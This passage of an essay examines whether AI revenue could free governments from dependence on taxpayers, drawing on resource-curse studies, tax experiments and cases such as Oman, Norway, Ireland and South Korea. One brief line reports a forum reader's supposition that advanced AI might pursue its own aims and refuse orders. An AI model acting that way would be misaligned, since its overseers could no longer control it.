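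The outlook is worse if foreigners own the machines, as they might in Europe, since most leading AI companies are American or Chinese. The deficit grows by 2.9 points if foreign investors finance all the additional capital and pay tax on it only in their own countries, but by only 0.8 points if European governments can tax that capital where companies use it.

These are scenarios, not forecasts. Bastani and colleagues also assume that everyone stays employed, so their figures probably understate the strain if automation puts many people out of work.

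### Less revenue or fewer payers

Taxpayers' leverage depends on the share of government revenue that comes from them. That share can stay high while the government gets poorer, so a larger deficit does not mean that taxpayers have lost leverage. The table compares a government today with two possible successors, using made-up figures.

| Source of revenue | Today | Less revenue | Same revenue, fewer payers |
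|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary households | 90 | 65 | 10 |
| AI companies and their owners | 10 | 15 | 90 |
| Total | 100 | 80 | 100 |
| Households' withdrawal loss | 90% | 81% | 10% |

A government whose revenue falls from 100 to 80 may have to close clinics, but it still gets 81% of its money from households, so it may be more anxious to keep their cooperation. In 1789 the French king summoned the Estates General for the first time since 1614 because he was running out of money. A government that collects 90 of its 100 from AI companies can keep every clinic open, but it would lose only a tenth of its revenue if households refused to pay.

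The main European scenario is much closer to the case of the government with less money. Taxes on labour fall only from 43% to 40% of revenue in the model, so workers would keep most of their fiscal leverage. The state of the budget is therefore a poor indicator of households' leverage, because they could lose nearly all of it during a boom in which the government's finances looked excellent.

### Whether democracies will regulate AI because they need the public

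Some people expect democracies to regulate AI in the public interest because they rely on a productive public. The argument can be set out as follows:

1. A democratic government gets most of its revenue from ordinary people's work and spending.
2. Dangerous or badly used AI would reduce this revenue, by harming people or making them less willing to pay.
3. The government would lose more in this way than it would gain by letting AI companies do as they liked.
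4. So it will regulate AI in the public interest.

Premise 1 is true today. Premise 2 is plausible for AI that puts millions of people out of work, because the government would soon notice the lost tax revenue. It is less convincing for rare disasters, because a model with a 1% chance of helping someone start a pandemic does not reduce this year's tax receipts unless the pandemic happens.

Premise 3 is already doubtful. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei points out that AI data centres account for a substantial part of US economic growth, which ties the government's interests to those of large technology companies. He thinks this helps explain why the companies are reluctant to criticise the government and why the government has supported extreme policies against regulation. As the head of Anthropic, he has a stake in these disputes, but the danger he describes comes from companies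 like his own.

Amodei shares the worry behind the replacement test. He writes that democracy is "ultimately backstopped" by the idea that the economy cannot operate without the population as a whole, and he fears that people are already starting to lose the leverage this gives them.

If AI did nearly all of the work, premise 1 would be false and the financial incentive in premise 3 would reverse. A government that got 90% of its revenue from AI companies would lose a lot of money by slowing them down. It would still have reason to prevent AI from destroying data centres or overthrowing it, so it would keep some safety rules. But it would have much less financial reason to protect people from dangers that left the AI running.

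The argument therefore fails at premise 1. Democracies might still regulate AI well because politicians want to win elections, but that is a different argument, and it assumes that elections would still constrain politicians even if governments no longer needed voters' taxes.

### Whether free societies will win because they produce more

A more ambitious argument says that competition between countries will protect freedom:

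1. Free, educated people invent and produce more than people living under a dictatorship.
2. Countries with more productive people become richer and stronger.
3. This will remain true as AI improves.
4. So free countries will stay ahead, and governments that want to keep up will have to leave their people free.

*Democracy Does Cause Growth* (2019), by Acemoglu, Naidu, Restrepo and Robinson, provides some of the best evidence for premise 1. They studied 175 countries between 1960 and 2010. Countries often become democratic during an economic slump, which can make democracy look better or worse for growth than it is, so they adjusted for each country's earlier growth and used waves of democratisation in neighbouring countries as a check. They estimated that becoming a democracy raises GDP per person by about 20% over the following 25 years, probably because democracies invest more, educate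 more children, reform their economies and have less unrest.

AI would affect these causes differently. Better schooling would add little to output if machines did the work, but investors might still prefer a country where the government could not seize their data centres. Democracy could therefore keep part of its economic advantage, but that part might matter much less than how early a country adopted AI. An economy that grew by 10% a year would gain 20% in less than two years, so a two-year lead in AI could raise output as much as a generation of democracy.

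The history of schools further weakens the link between freedom and productivity. Agustina Paglayan's *The Non-Democratic Roots of Mass Education* (2021) examines 109 countries over 200 years. State-controlled primary schooling typically began about a century before democracy. In three-quarters of the countries that became democratic, most children already had access to primary school. Paglayan found that, on average, becoming a democracy had little or no effect on primary enrolment.

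In *Education or Indoctrination?* (2022), Paglayan argued that rulers often built schools after civil wars or other mass violence because they wanted to teach children to obey. In Chile, for example, the government expanded primary schooling after the civil war of 1859, especially in provinces that had rebelled. This conflicts with Drago and Laine's explanation that governments build schools because educated people pay more tax.

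Kulveit and colleagues cite the same work to support their broader claim that governments educate people because they depend on them. The work is compatible with that claim if dependence includes the need for obedience. A ruler with enough machines to police the population might have less need to teach obedience, or might keep the schools as a cheap way to prevent trouble. Either way, the schools would not be evidence that the ruler needed free or productive citizens.

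Kulveit and colleagues also point to South Korea and Taiwan, where autocratic governments invested in education and the rule of law, and democracy followed about two generations later. These cases support the idea that education can lead to freedom, but they also show that a dictatorship can educate its people and grow its economy quickly for decades before it has to give up power.

Freedom helps countries attract scarce talent today. According to the think tank MacroPolo, about as many of the leading AI researchers at US institutions in 2022 came from China as from the United States. Many of them could have worked elsewhere, which gives them the kind of leverage merchants had in Bates and Lien's theory. They will keep that leverage only as long as AI companies need human researchers.

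AI could also make dictatorship cheaper. Etzioni argues in *Does AI bolster or undercut democracy* that total surveillance used to be expensive for dictators because it required armies of informants, and that AI can now watch everyone for pennies. He cites *AI-tocracy*, a study of China which found that local governments bought more facial-recognition AI after unrest and that these purchases reduced later unrest. It also found that the companies with these contracts went on to develop more new software, including products for commercial customers.

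Amodei wants democracies to keep the lead in AI, but his case does not depend much on their citizens being more productive. According to Daily Maverick's (2024) review of his essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he wants to use AI to make the West militarily unbeatable. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he proposes to slow autocracies down for a few years by denying them advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. Democracies could then develop AI more carefully and still stay ahead.

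This plan relies on control of the chip supply, so it could work even if AI replaced every worker. Democracies would have reason to expect to win as long as the controls hold and rivals cannot make good enough chips themselves. But the plan doesn't give them a reason to stay democratic afterwards, because a country that leads by having the most chips could take away its citizens' freedom and keep its lead. Amodei warns that governments that need AI tools to counter autocracies could also use them against their own people.

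The original argument fails at premise 3, which assumes that free people will keep producing what makes a country strong. Export controls can replace that premise in the argument that democracies will win, but not in the argument that governments have to leave people free.

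## What oil states and tax experiments show

If rulers listen to people because they need their taxes, rulers with another source of money should listen less. Oil states offer a way to check this. In 1970 Hossein Mahdavy argued that the government of Iran, which received large payments from foreigners for its oil, could grow without taxing its own citizens and was therefore freer to ignore them, bribe pressure groups and coerce dissidents. Later writers reversed an old slogan to describe this as "no representation without taxation".

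Political scientists call the general claim the political resource curse. The evidence that oil helps existing dictatorships survive is much stronger than the evidence that it turns democracies into dictatorships.

### Whether oil keeps dictators in power

In 2001, Michael Ross published the first statistical comparison across countries, which found that countries more dependent on oil exports scored lower on Polity, a widely used scale of democracy. Ross (2013) later pointed out in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* that such measures make a poor country look more dependent on oil than a rich country that produces just as much, because the poor country cannot afford to burn most of its oil and exports it instead. Many researchers have since switched to measuring the value of oil produced per person.

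Ross looked at 114 countries that were dictatorships in 1960, or at independence if that came later. None of those with high oil and gas income had successfully become democratic by 2006.

But oil states differ from other countries in more than their oil. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, tried to control for these differences with country fixed effects. This method compares each country with itself over time, to see whether it becomes more or less democratic as its oil income changes. Geography, colonial history and other factors that stay constant within a country therefore can't distort the result.

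Suppose an oil-rich monarchy scores 10 out of 100 for democracy, while a republic without oil scores 70. In a simple comparison, the 60-point gap would look like an effect of oil. Fixed effects compare each country with its own past, so if the monarchy also scored 10 before anyone found its oil, none of the gap would count as an effect of oil.

Using data going back to 1800, Haber and Menaldo found that countries did not become more authoritarian as they relied more on natural resources. Many of their estimates even pointed to a "resource blessing".

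Haber and Menaldo examined 53 resource-reliant countries one at a time and found only eight in which democracy seemed to decline as resource income rose. Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The big oil change*, reanalysed the same data and disagreed, arguing that a country can become more democratic and still be less democratic than it would have been without oil. Oil states did become more democratic on average after the mid-1970s, but countries without oil democratised further and faster.

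Their other main objection was that hardly any government depended on oil income for most of the two centuries in the data. No country produced as much as $100 of oil per person before 1918, and only four did in 1949, compared with 49 in 2006. Where there was oil, a handful of Western companies took most of the profit until governments nationalised the industry or forced better terms on them, mainly in the 1970s. By one estimate that Andersen and Ross cite, expropriation raised governments' share of oil profits from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974.

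The table gives their figures for the annual chance of a transition to democracy. It divides countries by the yearly value of their oil production per person, in 2007 dollars, first at a threshold of $100 and then at $500.

| Period | Under $100 | Over $100 | Under $500 | Over $500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1940–1980 | 1.67% | 1.74% | 1.66% | 1.90% |
| 1981–2002 | 3.70% | 1.56% | 3.51% | 0.74% |

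Until 1980, oil made no visible difference to how often countries became democratic. After that, countries without much oil became democratic at more than twice the rate of oil producers. At a constant annual chance of 3.70%, a country would have a 56% chance of becoming democratic within 22 years, compared with 29% at 1.56% a year and 15% at 0.74%.

Andersen and Ross found the same change when they reran Haber and Menaldo's model, with its fixed effects, and let the effect of oil differ before and after about 1980. The size of the effect depends on which year they use as the break. In one version, an extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowers a country's democracy score over five years by 1 point on a 100-point scale if the break is in 1980, and by 4.7 points if it is in 1984. They calculate that oil explains only about 3% of the variation in democracy scores among oil producers after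 1984, though they think their model understates the effect because it mixes dictatorships with democracies.

They also concede that they cannot prove why the change happened. Governments had just gained control of the oil money, which fits the theory. But democracy also spread through Latin America and Eastern Europe in the 1980s and 1990s and largely missed the Middle East, where much of the world's oil is. It is hard to tell from the timing alone whether oil or something else held the region back.

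Most published studies support Andersen and Ross. Ross reports that a meta-analysis by Ahmadov (2013) of 246 estimates from 29 studies found that oil has a negative, robust and nontrivial effect on democracy. However, combining studies cannot correct a mistake they share. Lall's *The Missing Dimension of the Political Resource Curse Debate* found that 27 of the 29 studies handled missing data mainly by dropping every incomplete observation. Dictatorships publish fewer statistics than democracies, so this left democracies overrepresented in the samples.

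Lall reanalysed seven influential studies using multiple imputation, which predicts each missing figure several times from the available data and counts the disagreement between the predictions as uncertainty. Lall found a curse in Haber and Menaldo's data, but only after the nationalisations of the 1970s, as Andersen and Ross had argued. The main result of Ross's 2001 article did not hold up. The case for a curse is therefore stronger than it was in 2001, but it covers a much shorter period of history.

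### How much depends on the Gulf

The pattern in that period may also come mostly from one region. Smith and Waldner (2021), in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, argue that any political resource curse is overwhelmingly confined to the oil monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. Since the early 1980s, Latin American oil producers have become democratic. Most African producers made some progress toward democracy and then stalled, and those in Southeast Asia split between new democracies and lasting dictatorships. Mexico and Indonesia produced a lot of oil under long-lived authoritarian governments, and both democratised around the end of the twentieth century.

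Smith and Waldner think the small Gulf states distort the statistics through survivorship bias, which arises when a sample contains only the cases that lasted. Without oil, a sheikhdom such as Qatar might have become part of a larger neighbour, and it would not be counted as a separate dictatorship. Oil may therefore have increased the number of small monarchies in the data without making any particular population less free.

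Brunei may have a similar history. Its sultan declined to join Malaysia in 1963, and the country became independent on its own in 1984. *Colonial origins of the resource curse* traces the link between Brunei's oil and its government to the first exploration under colonial rule. Naosuke Mukoyama's *Fueling Sovereignty* (2024) extends the argument to Qatar and Bahrain, which also became separate states after Britain protected their rulers and companies found oil.

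After correcting for this bias, Smith and Waldner find no evidence of a curse. They suggest that oil has helped some new democracies last.

This is a serious objection to the claim that the curse is a general law. It is less damaging to the narrower idea that rulers listen less when they don't need taxpayers, because the Gulf monarchies have needed them least. Mexico's government drew a lot of revenue from oil in 2000, but it also taxed a large workforce. If the effect appears only when oil pays for nearly everything, it could easily go undetected in a study that leaves out the Gulf. However, ruling families governed the Gulf under British protection before the oil money arrived, so their lack of accountability may have older causes.

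### When a democracy has oil

Norway is the standard example of a country that escaped the curse. It gave the vote to all men in 1898 and to women in 1913, long before it found a large oilfield in 1969, and its democracy has remained among the strongest in the world. The state takes most of the profit from oil and puts it into a fund that invests abroad. Since 2017 governments have aimed to spend no more than about 3% of the fund's value in a normal year.

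Norwegians also still pay income tax and a 25% sales tax on most goods. Their government would be in serious trouble if they stopped working or paying, so they have kept the leverage that oil should remove, according to the theory. Norway's record is good evidence that a strong democracy can manage enormous resource wealth, but we can learn little from it about what a democracy does once it no longer needs its taxpayers.

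Masi and Ricciuti (2019), in *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy*, looked for a similar pattern in 12 developing countries. They compared each one with a "synthetic" twin, a weighted mix of countries that had not had large oil discoveries but had matched it closely beforehand. After the year in which a country's oil discoveries peaked, democracy was on average 8% lower than in its twin. Cameroon, for example, scored −4 on a scale from −10 to 10, while its twin reached 6.

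India and Colombia were the only two countries that were highly democratic before the peak, and Masi and Ricciuti found no effect in either. This fits Norway's experience, but two countries are very few, and the comparison is rough, since Colombia's twin is 88% Spain. Discoveries also begin to decline at the peak, so the study is partly about how rulers behave when they expect less oil in future.

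Other evidence on democracies is mixed. Ross describes some studies in which oil makes them more stable, some in which it makes no difference, and some in which it helps bring down poorer ones. Lall's reanalysis suggests that since 1980 oil and other non-tax revenue has made democracies more likely to collapse. There are too few oil-rich democracies to settle the matter, and Venezuela could be cited for either side. Oil arguably paid for decades of democracy there, and later for much of Hugo Chávez's rule, under which that democracy decayed.

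Timor-Leste may be the most relevant case, because its government depends very little on taxpayers. For years, withdrawals from its petroleum fund have covered more than four-fifths of public spending. Yet it holds competitive elections, and power has changed hands peacefully several times since independence in 2002, so a government can evidently answer to voters without needing much of their money. Timor-Leste is small, however, and won its independence through a long popular struggle, which may have given voters influence over politicians that taxes did not.

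Oil money may also give incumbents an advantage without ending elections. Ross cites five studies of states and towns in the United States, Brazil and Argentina, and all five found that windfalls from oil or from central government helped elected officials stay in office longer.

### Why Oman built schools and Equatorial Guinea did not

People can live well under a ruler who does not answer to them, if the ruler has some other reason to look after them. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and in both countries a ruler who took power in the 1970s kept it for decades. *From Rents to Welfare* (Eibl and Hertog, 2023) compares child survival in the two countries. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, far below the Middle Eastern average of 32. In Equatorial Guinea, infant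 deaths fell from 263 to 109, still above the average of 89 for sub-Saharan Africa.

The true gap would be wider than these figures suggest, because child mortality normally counts deaths up to the age of five and infant mortality only those in the first year. But the comparison somewhat favors Oman, which began exporting oil in 1967, whereas Equatorial Guinea had little until the mid-1990s and so had far less time to spend the revenue. That doesn't account for the whole gap, since by 2010 Equatorial Guinea had been rich for more than a decade.

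Eibl and Hertog trace Oman's generosity to its people to fear of revolution. At first, oil money did little for ordinary Omanis. Sultan Said spent 75% of his 1968 budget on defence, 1.3% on health and 0.8% on education. He thought schools led to rebellion, and told British diplomats, "This is why you lost India, you educated the people."

A left-wing revolt began in Oman's southern region of Dhofar in 1965, and by 1968 its leaders wanted to overthrow the monarchy throughout the country. In 1970, as the rebels gained ground and a second movement attacked towns in the north, the sultan's son Qaboos deposed him with British help. Qaboos and his advisers believed that development would prevent a revolution. The number of pupils rose from 750 in June 1970 to 10,000 by the end of that year, and the number of schools rose from 3 in 1970 to 68 in 1973. Fast-growing oil income let him keep spending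 heavily on the army too, and by 1976 he had defeated the revolt.

To see whether other rulers reacted the same way, Eibl and Hertog compared countries that faced a serious movement to replace the government with similar countries that did not. In oil-rich countries, such a threat raised secondary school enrolment by about 15 percentage points over 15 years and reduced inequality in health care and education. In countries without much oil, it brought no consistent improvement, probably because their governments could not pay for both soldiers and schools. Separatist movements had no consistent effect either. The main results hold even without the Middle East and North Africa.

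A government that does not need taxpayers may still provide public services if it fears being overthrown. Omanis gained schools and clinics because some of them might have overthrown the sultan, and the government kept providing these services long after that threat had gone. But Omanis did not gain control of the government. Qaboos ruled as an absolute monarch until he died in 2020, and across all the countries in the study, governments became more repressive after such threats.

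Left-wing movements account for most of the effect, and it is unclear whether a religious or far-right revolt would push rulers to spend in the same way. Eibl and Hertog also did not test whether oil-rich rulers who face no threat do less for their people than rulers without oil.

### Whether taxes make people demand more

The effect of taxation is hard to isolate by comparing countries, because oil money also pays for police and patronage and gives rulers more reason to hold on to power. Some researchers have therefore tested one part of the theory on its own, the idea that people demand more from a government that taxes them.

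The most realistic test took place in Kananga, a large city in the Democratic Republic of Congo. In 2016 the provincial government started to collect property tax from ordinary households, most of which had never paid a formal tax. It chose at random which of the city's 356 neighbourhoods its collectors would visit. The collectors went door to door, registered owners, wrote a tax number on a wall of each house and asked for the money. Weigel (2020), in *The Participation Dividend of Taxation*, reports that the share of owners who paid rose from 0.1% to 11.6%.

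Weigel then measured whether people tried to influence the government. Residents could attend a public meeting with officials or take a written evaluation of the government to a drop box in the city centre. In neighbourhoods that the collectors had visited, participation was about 5 percentage points higher, an increase of 31%. Taking part cost the average participant about a day's household income in travel and lost time. The effect was still present about eight months after the collectors' visits.

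Property tax brought in just under 5% of the province's revenue, so households could not have done much damage by refusing to pay. Nearly nine in ten did not pay, but households still demanded more of the government once it had asked them to. People may therefore make demands as taxpayers even when the government depends little on their money, but such a government may also find those demands easy to ignore.

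Other experiments have found weaker effects, or none. Paler (2013), in *Keeping the Public Purse*, studied 1,863 people in Indonesia during a public awareness campaign that led some to think of public money as taxes and others to think of it as a windfall. The tax group did more to monitor the government and to oppose the politicians in office. But when Paler also told people how the government had spent the money, the windfall group cared as much about misuse as the tax group.

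*Taxation, Loss Aversion, and Accountability* (Martin 2016) reports laboratory games in Uganda in which a "leader" divided a common fund and a "citizen" could pay to punish the leader for keeping too much. Sometimes the fund came from a tax on the citizen and sometimes it was free money. Taxation made citizens about 12% more willing to punish overall, and made the group with the most experience of paying tax 30% more willing. Sjursen (2018) also simulated taxation and political participation in a laboratory. Such games let researchers change only the source of the money, but punishing a stranger in a game is much safer than confronting a real official.

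The largest of these experiments found almost no difference between taxes and other sources of revenue. De la Cuesta, Milner and colleagues (2018), in *On Revenues and Accountability*, read short statements about expected public spending to representative samples of people in Ghana and Uganda. Some heard that the money would come from taxes, and others that it would come from oil or foreign aid. More than half signed a petition for greater transparency, and about half gave money to groups that campaign for good government. People who were told the money would come from taxes were no more likely to do either, even if they paid income tax.

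### Loss, ownership and a sign of capacity

These results look contradictory, but they may partly reflect different reasons why taxation could affect people.

Martin's explanation is loss aversion, the tendency to mind losing something more than one enjoys gaining it. Suppose someone earns $100 and counts each dollar lost as twice as important as a dollar gained. The government has $20 per person to spend on public services, and an official steals half of it. If the $20 came from oil, the person expected $100 and gets $110 worth of income and services instead of $120. The theft reduces a gain, so the person's satisfaction falls by 10 units. If the $20 came from taxing the person's wages, honest spending would have restored the original $100, but the theft leaves only $90. That $10 loss counts double, so satisfaction falls by 20 units. If protesting would itself lower satisfaction by 15 units,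 only the taxed person protests.

This can happen even when people cannot refuse to pay and so cannot bargain, but only if they notice the tax. Much of the tax people pay in Ghana and Uganda is value-added tax, which is hidden in the price of goods. This may help explain why de la Cuesta and colleagues found so little.

A second explanation is that people may keep watch over any public money they regard as their own, which can include oil revenue as well as taxes. If Ghanaians think the oil belongs to the nation, they will be as angry when an official steals oil money as when one steals tax money. That would fit the results from Ghana and Uganda, and it would mean that windfalls need not make people passive.

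The Congolese evidence points to other explanations. If payment itself created a sense of loss or entitlement, those who paid should have participated more than those who did not, but Weigel found no such link. People whom the collectors had registered were more likely to participate, whether or not they paid. Perhaps the visit was a sign of state capacity, since a government that can find every house and collect money may seem worth lobbying. People in the visited neighbourhoods did come to think that the government raised more revenue and lost less of it to theft. The effect was also larger where people had had less prior contact with the state, but repeated visits had no more effect than a single one.

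Weigel thinks bargaining fits the evidence best. At the public meetings, most comments were demands for better services or a greater say in return for paying tax in future. One resident complained that the government did nothing about the erosion threatening the neighbourhood, and asked, "so why should we pay?" Bargaining doesn't fully explain the turnout, since people who had already paid also came, although they had nothing left to withhold that year.

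Which explanation is right matters for any government that stops taxing its people. If people need a tax bill to make them angry, their demands will fade when the bills stop. If they mainly need to know what the government does with money they consider theirs, as Paler's results suggest, then publishing the accounts might have much of the effect that taxation has.

### What rulers do about it

Even if taxation makes people demand more, a ruler might ignore them. None of these experiments tested whether politicians gave people what they asked for. De la Cuesta and colleagues also surveyed more than 500 members of parliament in the two countries, who expected money from taxes, oil and aid to benefit the public about equally. The survey is evidence of what politicians believe but not of how they act.

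Evidence from Brazil comes closer. In *Tax Me, but Spend Wisely?* (2017), Lucie Gadenne studied a programme that helped towns collect more of their own taxes. The towns used the extra revenue to improve their schools, but their schools did not improve when the extra money came from central government. Ross describes another Brazilian study in which towns with growing oil revenue reported higher spending on public services, though much of the money seems to have gone missing. The mayors in both studies had to win elections, so dictatorships might react differently.

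Governments can also respond to taxpayers' demands by taxing them less. Uganda had a tax on all adult men that it enforced with prison sentences. It abolished the tax after the opposition rallied voters against it, and according to Martin, many local observers think people have been less engaged with the government since.

There is good evidence that since about 1980 oil-rich dictatorships have been less likely to become democratic, and some evidence that trying to tax people can make them demand more. It is much less clear that this effect of taxation explains the pattern in oil states. Researchers still disagree about how much the cross-country pattern depends on the Gulf, whether oil harms established democracies, and whether people care more about tax money than about other public money.

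No large, long-established democracy has stopped needing most of its taxpayers, so the case that matters most for AI remains untested. Norway kept taxing its people despite its oil revenue, and Timor-Leste has relied on petroleum for almost all of its short history.

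## How far revenue from AI resembles revenue from oil

Drago and Laine base their idea of an "intelligence curse" on what happened in oil states, but they expect AI to be worse for people than oil. A ruler funded by oil can manage without most people's taxes but still needs some people to run the wells, keep the accounts and guard the palace. AI and robots could do all of this work. Oil also runs out, or loses its value as the world switches fuels, so these rulers have some reason to prepare people for other industries. Drago and Laine think rulers funded by AI will have much less reason to do so, because AI should keep improving.

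One reader on an online forum did not believe the standard story of the resource curse, and thought Norway and the Democratic Republic of Congo, two of Drago and Laine's examples, differ in too many ways to show that good institutions saved Norway from it. Another thought AI was not much like a resource. This reader argued that an oil field is worth roughly the same whatever its owner does, but an AI company can't just collect rent, because it has to keep spending on better models or its rivals will overtake it. The reader did not find this difference reassuring, since companies in such a race would have little to spare for people they did not need.

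The objection about Norway and Congo is sound. Congo went through brutal colonial rule, dictatorship and war, so its minerals alone can hardly explain its poverty. But the evidence that oil helps dictators survive comes from dozens of countries and does not depend on these two. Whether that evidence applies to AI depends on how AI revenue differs from oil revenue.

### Who gets the money

Oil seems to have started helping dictators only when their governments took the profits from Western companies, mainly in the 1970s. Andersen and Ross describe how, until then, the companies also controlled the shipping and marketing of almost all the world's oil. This let them keep much of the profit through transfer pricing, in which one part of a company sells to another at a price the company chooses. If a subsidiary in Iran sold its oil cheaply to one in London, the profit appeared in London.

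AI revenue today looks more like oil revenue before the 1970s than since, because private companies receive it and governments get only what they can tax. The findings about oil-rich dictatorships therefore apply to AI mainly where a government owns the AI companies or takes most of their profits.

Private ownership makes it harder for a government to live on AI income and ignore its people. But people can lose influence over a government that answers to companies, just as they can over one with its own oil money. Iran nationalised its oil in 1951, and two years later Britain and the United States helped overthrow the prime minister who had led the effort.

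Competition might leave very little rent for anyone. Suppose an employer pays $100 in wages for a job that AI can do with $10 of computing. A company with the only capable model could charge almost $100 and keep nearly $90 as rent. But if anyone can download a free model that does the same job with $15 of computing, the company can charge only about $15, and its rent falls to about $5. Employers save the other $85, and competition would lead them to pass much of that on to their customers.

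The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are some months behind the leading models. A company with a better model can therefore earn a large rent for a while, especially in work such as share trading, where a small advantage is worth a lot. It will struggle to keep that rent unless its model stays ahead.

Rent can also move to whatever is still scarce, such as the memory chips that AI systems need. South Korea's finance ministry expects the chipmakers Samsung Electronics and SK hynix to make a combined operating profit of 638 trillion won in 2026, up from 91 trillion in 2025, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea forecasts record tax revenue in 2026 amid semiconductor boom* (2026). The 2026 figure is about $470 billion, more than ten times OpenAI's annualized revenue as of August. Chip factories take years to build, so most of the increase must come from higher prices, which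 new factories could bring down.

The objection that competition will prevent AI rents is a good reply to the comparison with oil, but it does little to answer the worry behind it. Low prices help people who have money to spend, but they do not make anyone's work necessary again. In the example, the worker loses a $100 job whether the AI company keeps $90 or $5. An oil-rich government can ignore people who could still earn a living and pay tax. Cheap AI could leave a government with people who earn almost nothing it could tax, even if no company or ruler collected a large rent.

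### One industry or the whole economy

Oil usually comes from an enclave, an industry that employs few people and has few ties to the businesses around it. A government can take the oil money and neglect everyone else, but people outside the industry still have work. AI companies sell to hospitals, banks and shops across the economy. While these businesses employ people, a government that wants more tax from AI has a reason to keep the rest of the economy healthy, which makes AI revenue better for people than oil revenue. Once AI does most of the work in those businesses too, AI's wide use becomes a disadvantage, because people have no other industry to work in.

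One forum reader pointed out that AI, unlike oil money, could make medicine, food and teaching much cheaper. Looking after everyone would then take less generosity, and a few powerful people who care a little might be enough. But AI could also raise the price of land and energy by adding to demand for them.

### Whether the income can move or run out

Governments could nationalise so many oil fields partly because companies couldn't move them abroad. AI companies can move their models and profits much more easily, so a democracy will find them harder to tax or regulate, which in this respect makes AI worse than oil for most people.

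Drago and Laine are right that AI cannot run out in the way oil does. But AI's owners can still lose their income, as Chile did when a new technology replaced its main export. By 1900 the Chilean government got about half of its revenue from iodine and nitrate, a fertiliser. German chemists then learned to make nitrate from the air. Chile's trade declined after the First World War, and in 1924 the government introduced an income tax.

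A better or cheaper model could wipe out an AI company's profits in the same way. But when Chile lost its nitrate income, its government could tax people who were still earning wages. A government that loses its AI revenue because AI has become cheap might have few wages to tax. If so, the loss would do much less to restore people's leverage than it did in Chile.

The prospect of losing oil income can also improve people's lives without giving them power. Saudi Arabia has tried to prepare for lower oil demand, and the share of Saudi women in the workforce roughly doubled between 2017 and 2023. The government also introduced a sales tax in 2018 and tripled it to 15% in 2020, but Saudis have no elected parliament that could refuse the tax.

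### Who runs and guards the state

Some Gulf rulers already need very little work from their citizens. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, only about one resident in ten is a citizen. Foreigners do most of the work, and the government can deport them. Bahrain has recruited police from Pakistan. Yet citizens of these countries generally have good health care, subsidies and a chance of a well-paid government job, while many of the foreigners who do the work live in poor conditions.

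Some oil-rich monarchies look after their citizens, which is a problem for the simplest version of the intelligence curse, which says that rulers will neglect people whose work brings in no money. These rulers can afford to do so because they have few citizens relative to their income. They also need loyal citizens as officers, officials and supporters against rival members of the ruling family. A ruler with reliable machines might not need those citizens, and might not fear the kind of revolt that led Oman's sultan to build schools. AI could therefore be much worse for citizens than oil.

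Unlike oil, AI could also act on its own. One forum reader objected that advanced AI might have aims different from any human's and no interest in taking orders. In that case, even the ruler's control of the income would be insecure.

### Whether good institutions come first

Most of the largest AI and chip companies outside China are based in democracies with working courts and independent newspapers. Most countries that found oil while poor or under a dictatorship had a worse starting point. A forum reader added that it is easier never to build a school than to close one that children already attend, so voters may defend services that people in a poor oil state never had.

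Even when a state needs its people, voters do not always preserve the programs that help them. In 2021 the United States temporarily increased its payments to families with children. Congress let the increase lapse, and child poverty, by the official measure that counts such payments, more than doubled in 2022. An established school system would be harder to abandon than a temporary payment, but the example is a reason not to assume that a rich democracy would protect one.

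### Ireland and its three largest taxpayers

Ireland is a rich democracy that gets much of its revenue from a few companies. Its corporation tax came to almost €33 billion in 2025, according to NewsIreland.EU's *Irish corporate tax income surges 17 percent* (2026). That was 24% of all tax revenue, up from 8% in 2010. The Irish Fiscal Advisory Council's *Pre-Budget 2027 Statement* (2026) estimates that Apple, Microsoft and the drug maker Eli Lilly together paid almost half of the corporation tax. If they left, the government would lose more than a tenth of its tax revenue, not counting the taxes their staff pay.

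Much of the profit comes from worldwide sales based on patents and software that the companies hold in Ireland. Ireland now collects far more tax than its own economy would generate because multinationals choose to book profits there, whereas transfer pricing once kept oil profits out of the countries that produced the oil.

The tax is only partly a return on AI. But in *More concentration, more risk*, Cronin (2026) estimates that two technology companies paid almost 40% of it in 2024, and warns that future receipts depend partly on whether the industry's huge investment in AI pays off.

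Drago and Laine suggest watching for when a government's revenue starts to look more like a resource-rich state's than an average rich country's. They put corporate taxes at 11.5% of government revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, and oil at about 30% in Norway. By this measure, Ireland is already closer to Norway than to the OECD average.

But the Irish government still spends on its people. It plans to spend about €6 of every €7 it collects in corporation tax, according to the fiscal council's estimate in The Irish Times' *Budget puts public finances on worse trajectory, watchdog warns* (2026). The council mainly complains that the government spends too much. The council expects a surplus of €9 billion in 2026, which would be a deficit of €11 billion without the corporation tax it considers potentially temporary.

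We would expect this from politicians who want to win elections, but it is a poor test of the intelligence curse. Three-quarters of Ireland's tax revenue comes from taxes other than corporation tax, mostly on people's incomes and spending. Even the technology industry is not a true enclave, since the council describes its foreign-owned companies as major contributors to income tax, social insurance and sales tax. Companies that pay a large share of a government's revenue may still need many people to earn that money.

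Ireland is better evidence that companies gain leverage when a government relies on them. In 2016 the European Commission ordered it to collect up to €13 billion in unpaid tax from Apple. Ireland joined Apple in fighting the order, saying that it had given the company no special treatment. They lost in 2024. The government may have believed its legal case, but it also had a strong interest in keeping multinationals happy.

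Ireland has since gained from the international agreement on a minimum corporate tax. The 15% rate should bring in an extra €5 billion next year and €3 billion a year in the longer term, according to The Irish Times' *OECD ‘top-up’ corporate tax to deliver €5bn boost to exchequer next year* (2026). Ireland had long attracted companies with a 12.5% rate, and could raise it with less fear of losing them because other countries were adopting the same minimum.

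The government is also saving some of the money. BBC News' *Irish government to divert billions of extra euros to savings funds* reports that two long-term funds should hold about €24 billion by the end of 2026. Cronin thinks the government should save more than the 13% of corporation tax it planned to set aside between 2026 and 2030. Savings would help Ireland survive the loss of a big taxpayer, but they would not give the public more control over the money.

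### South Korea's chip boom

South Korea's revenue is changing faster. Corporate tax made up less than 23% of its national tax revenue in 2025 and should exceed 28% in 2026. Companies pay part of the tax on a year's profits in the following year, so the government expects another jump in 2027. Park (2026), in *Korea's corporate tax revenue to top $149 bil. in 2027*, reports a forecast for that year of 216.7 trillion won from corporate tax, compared with 180 trillion from income tax.

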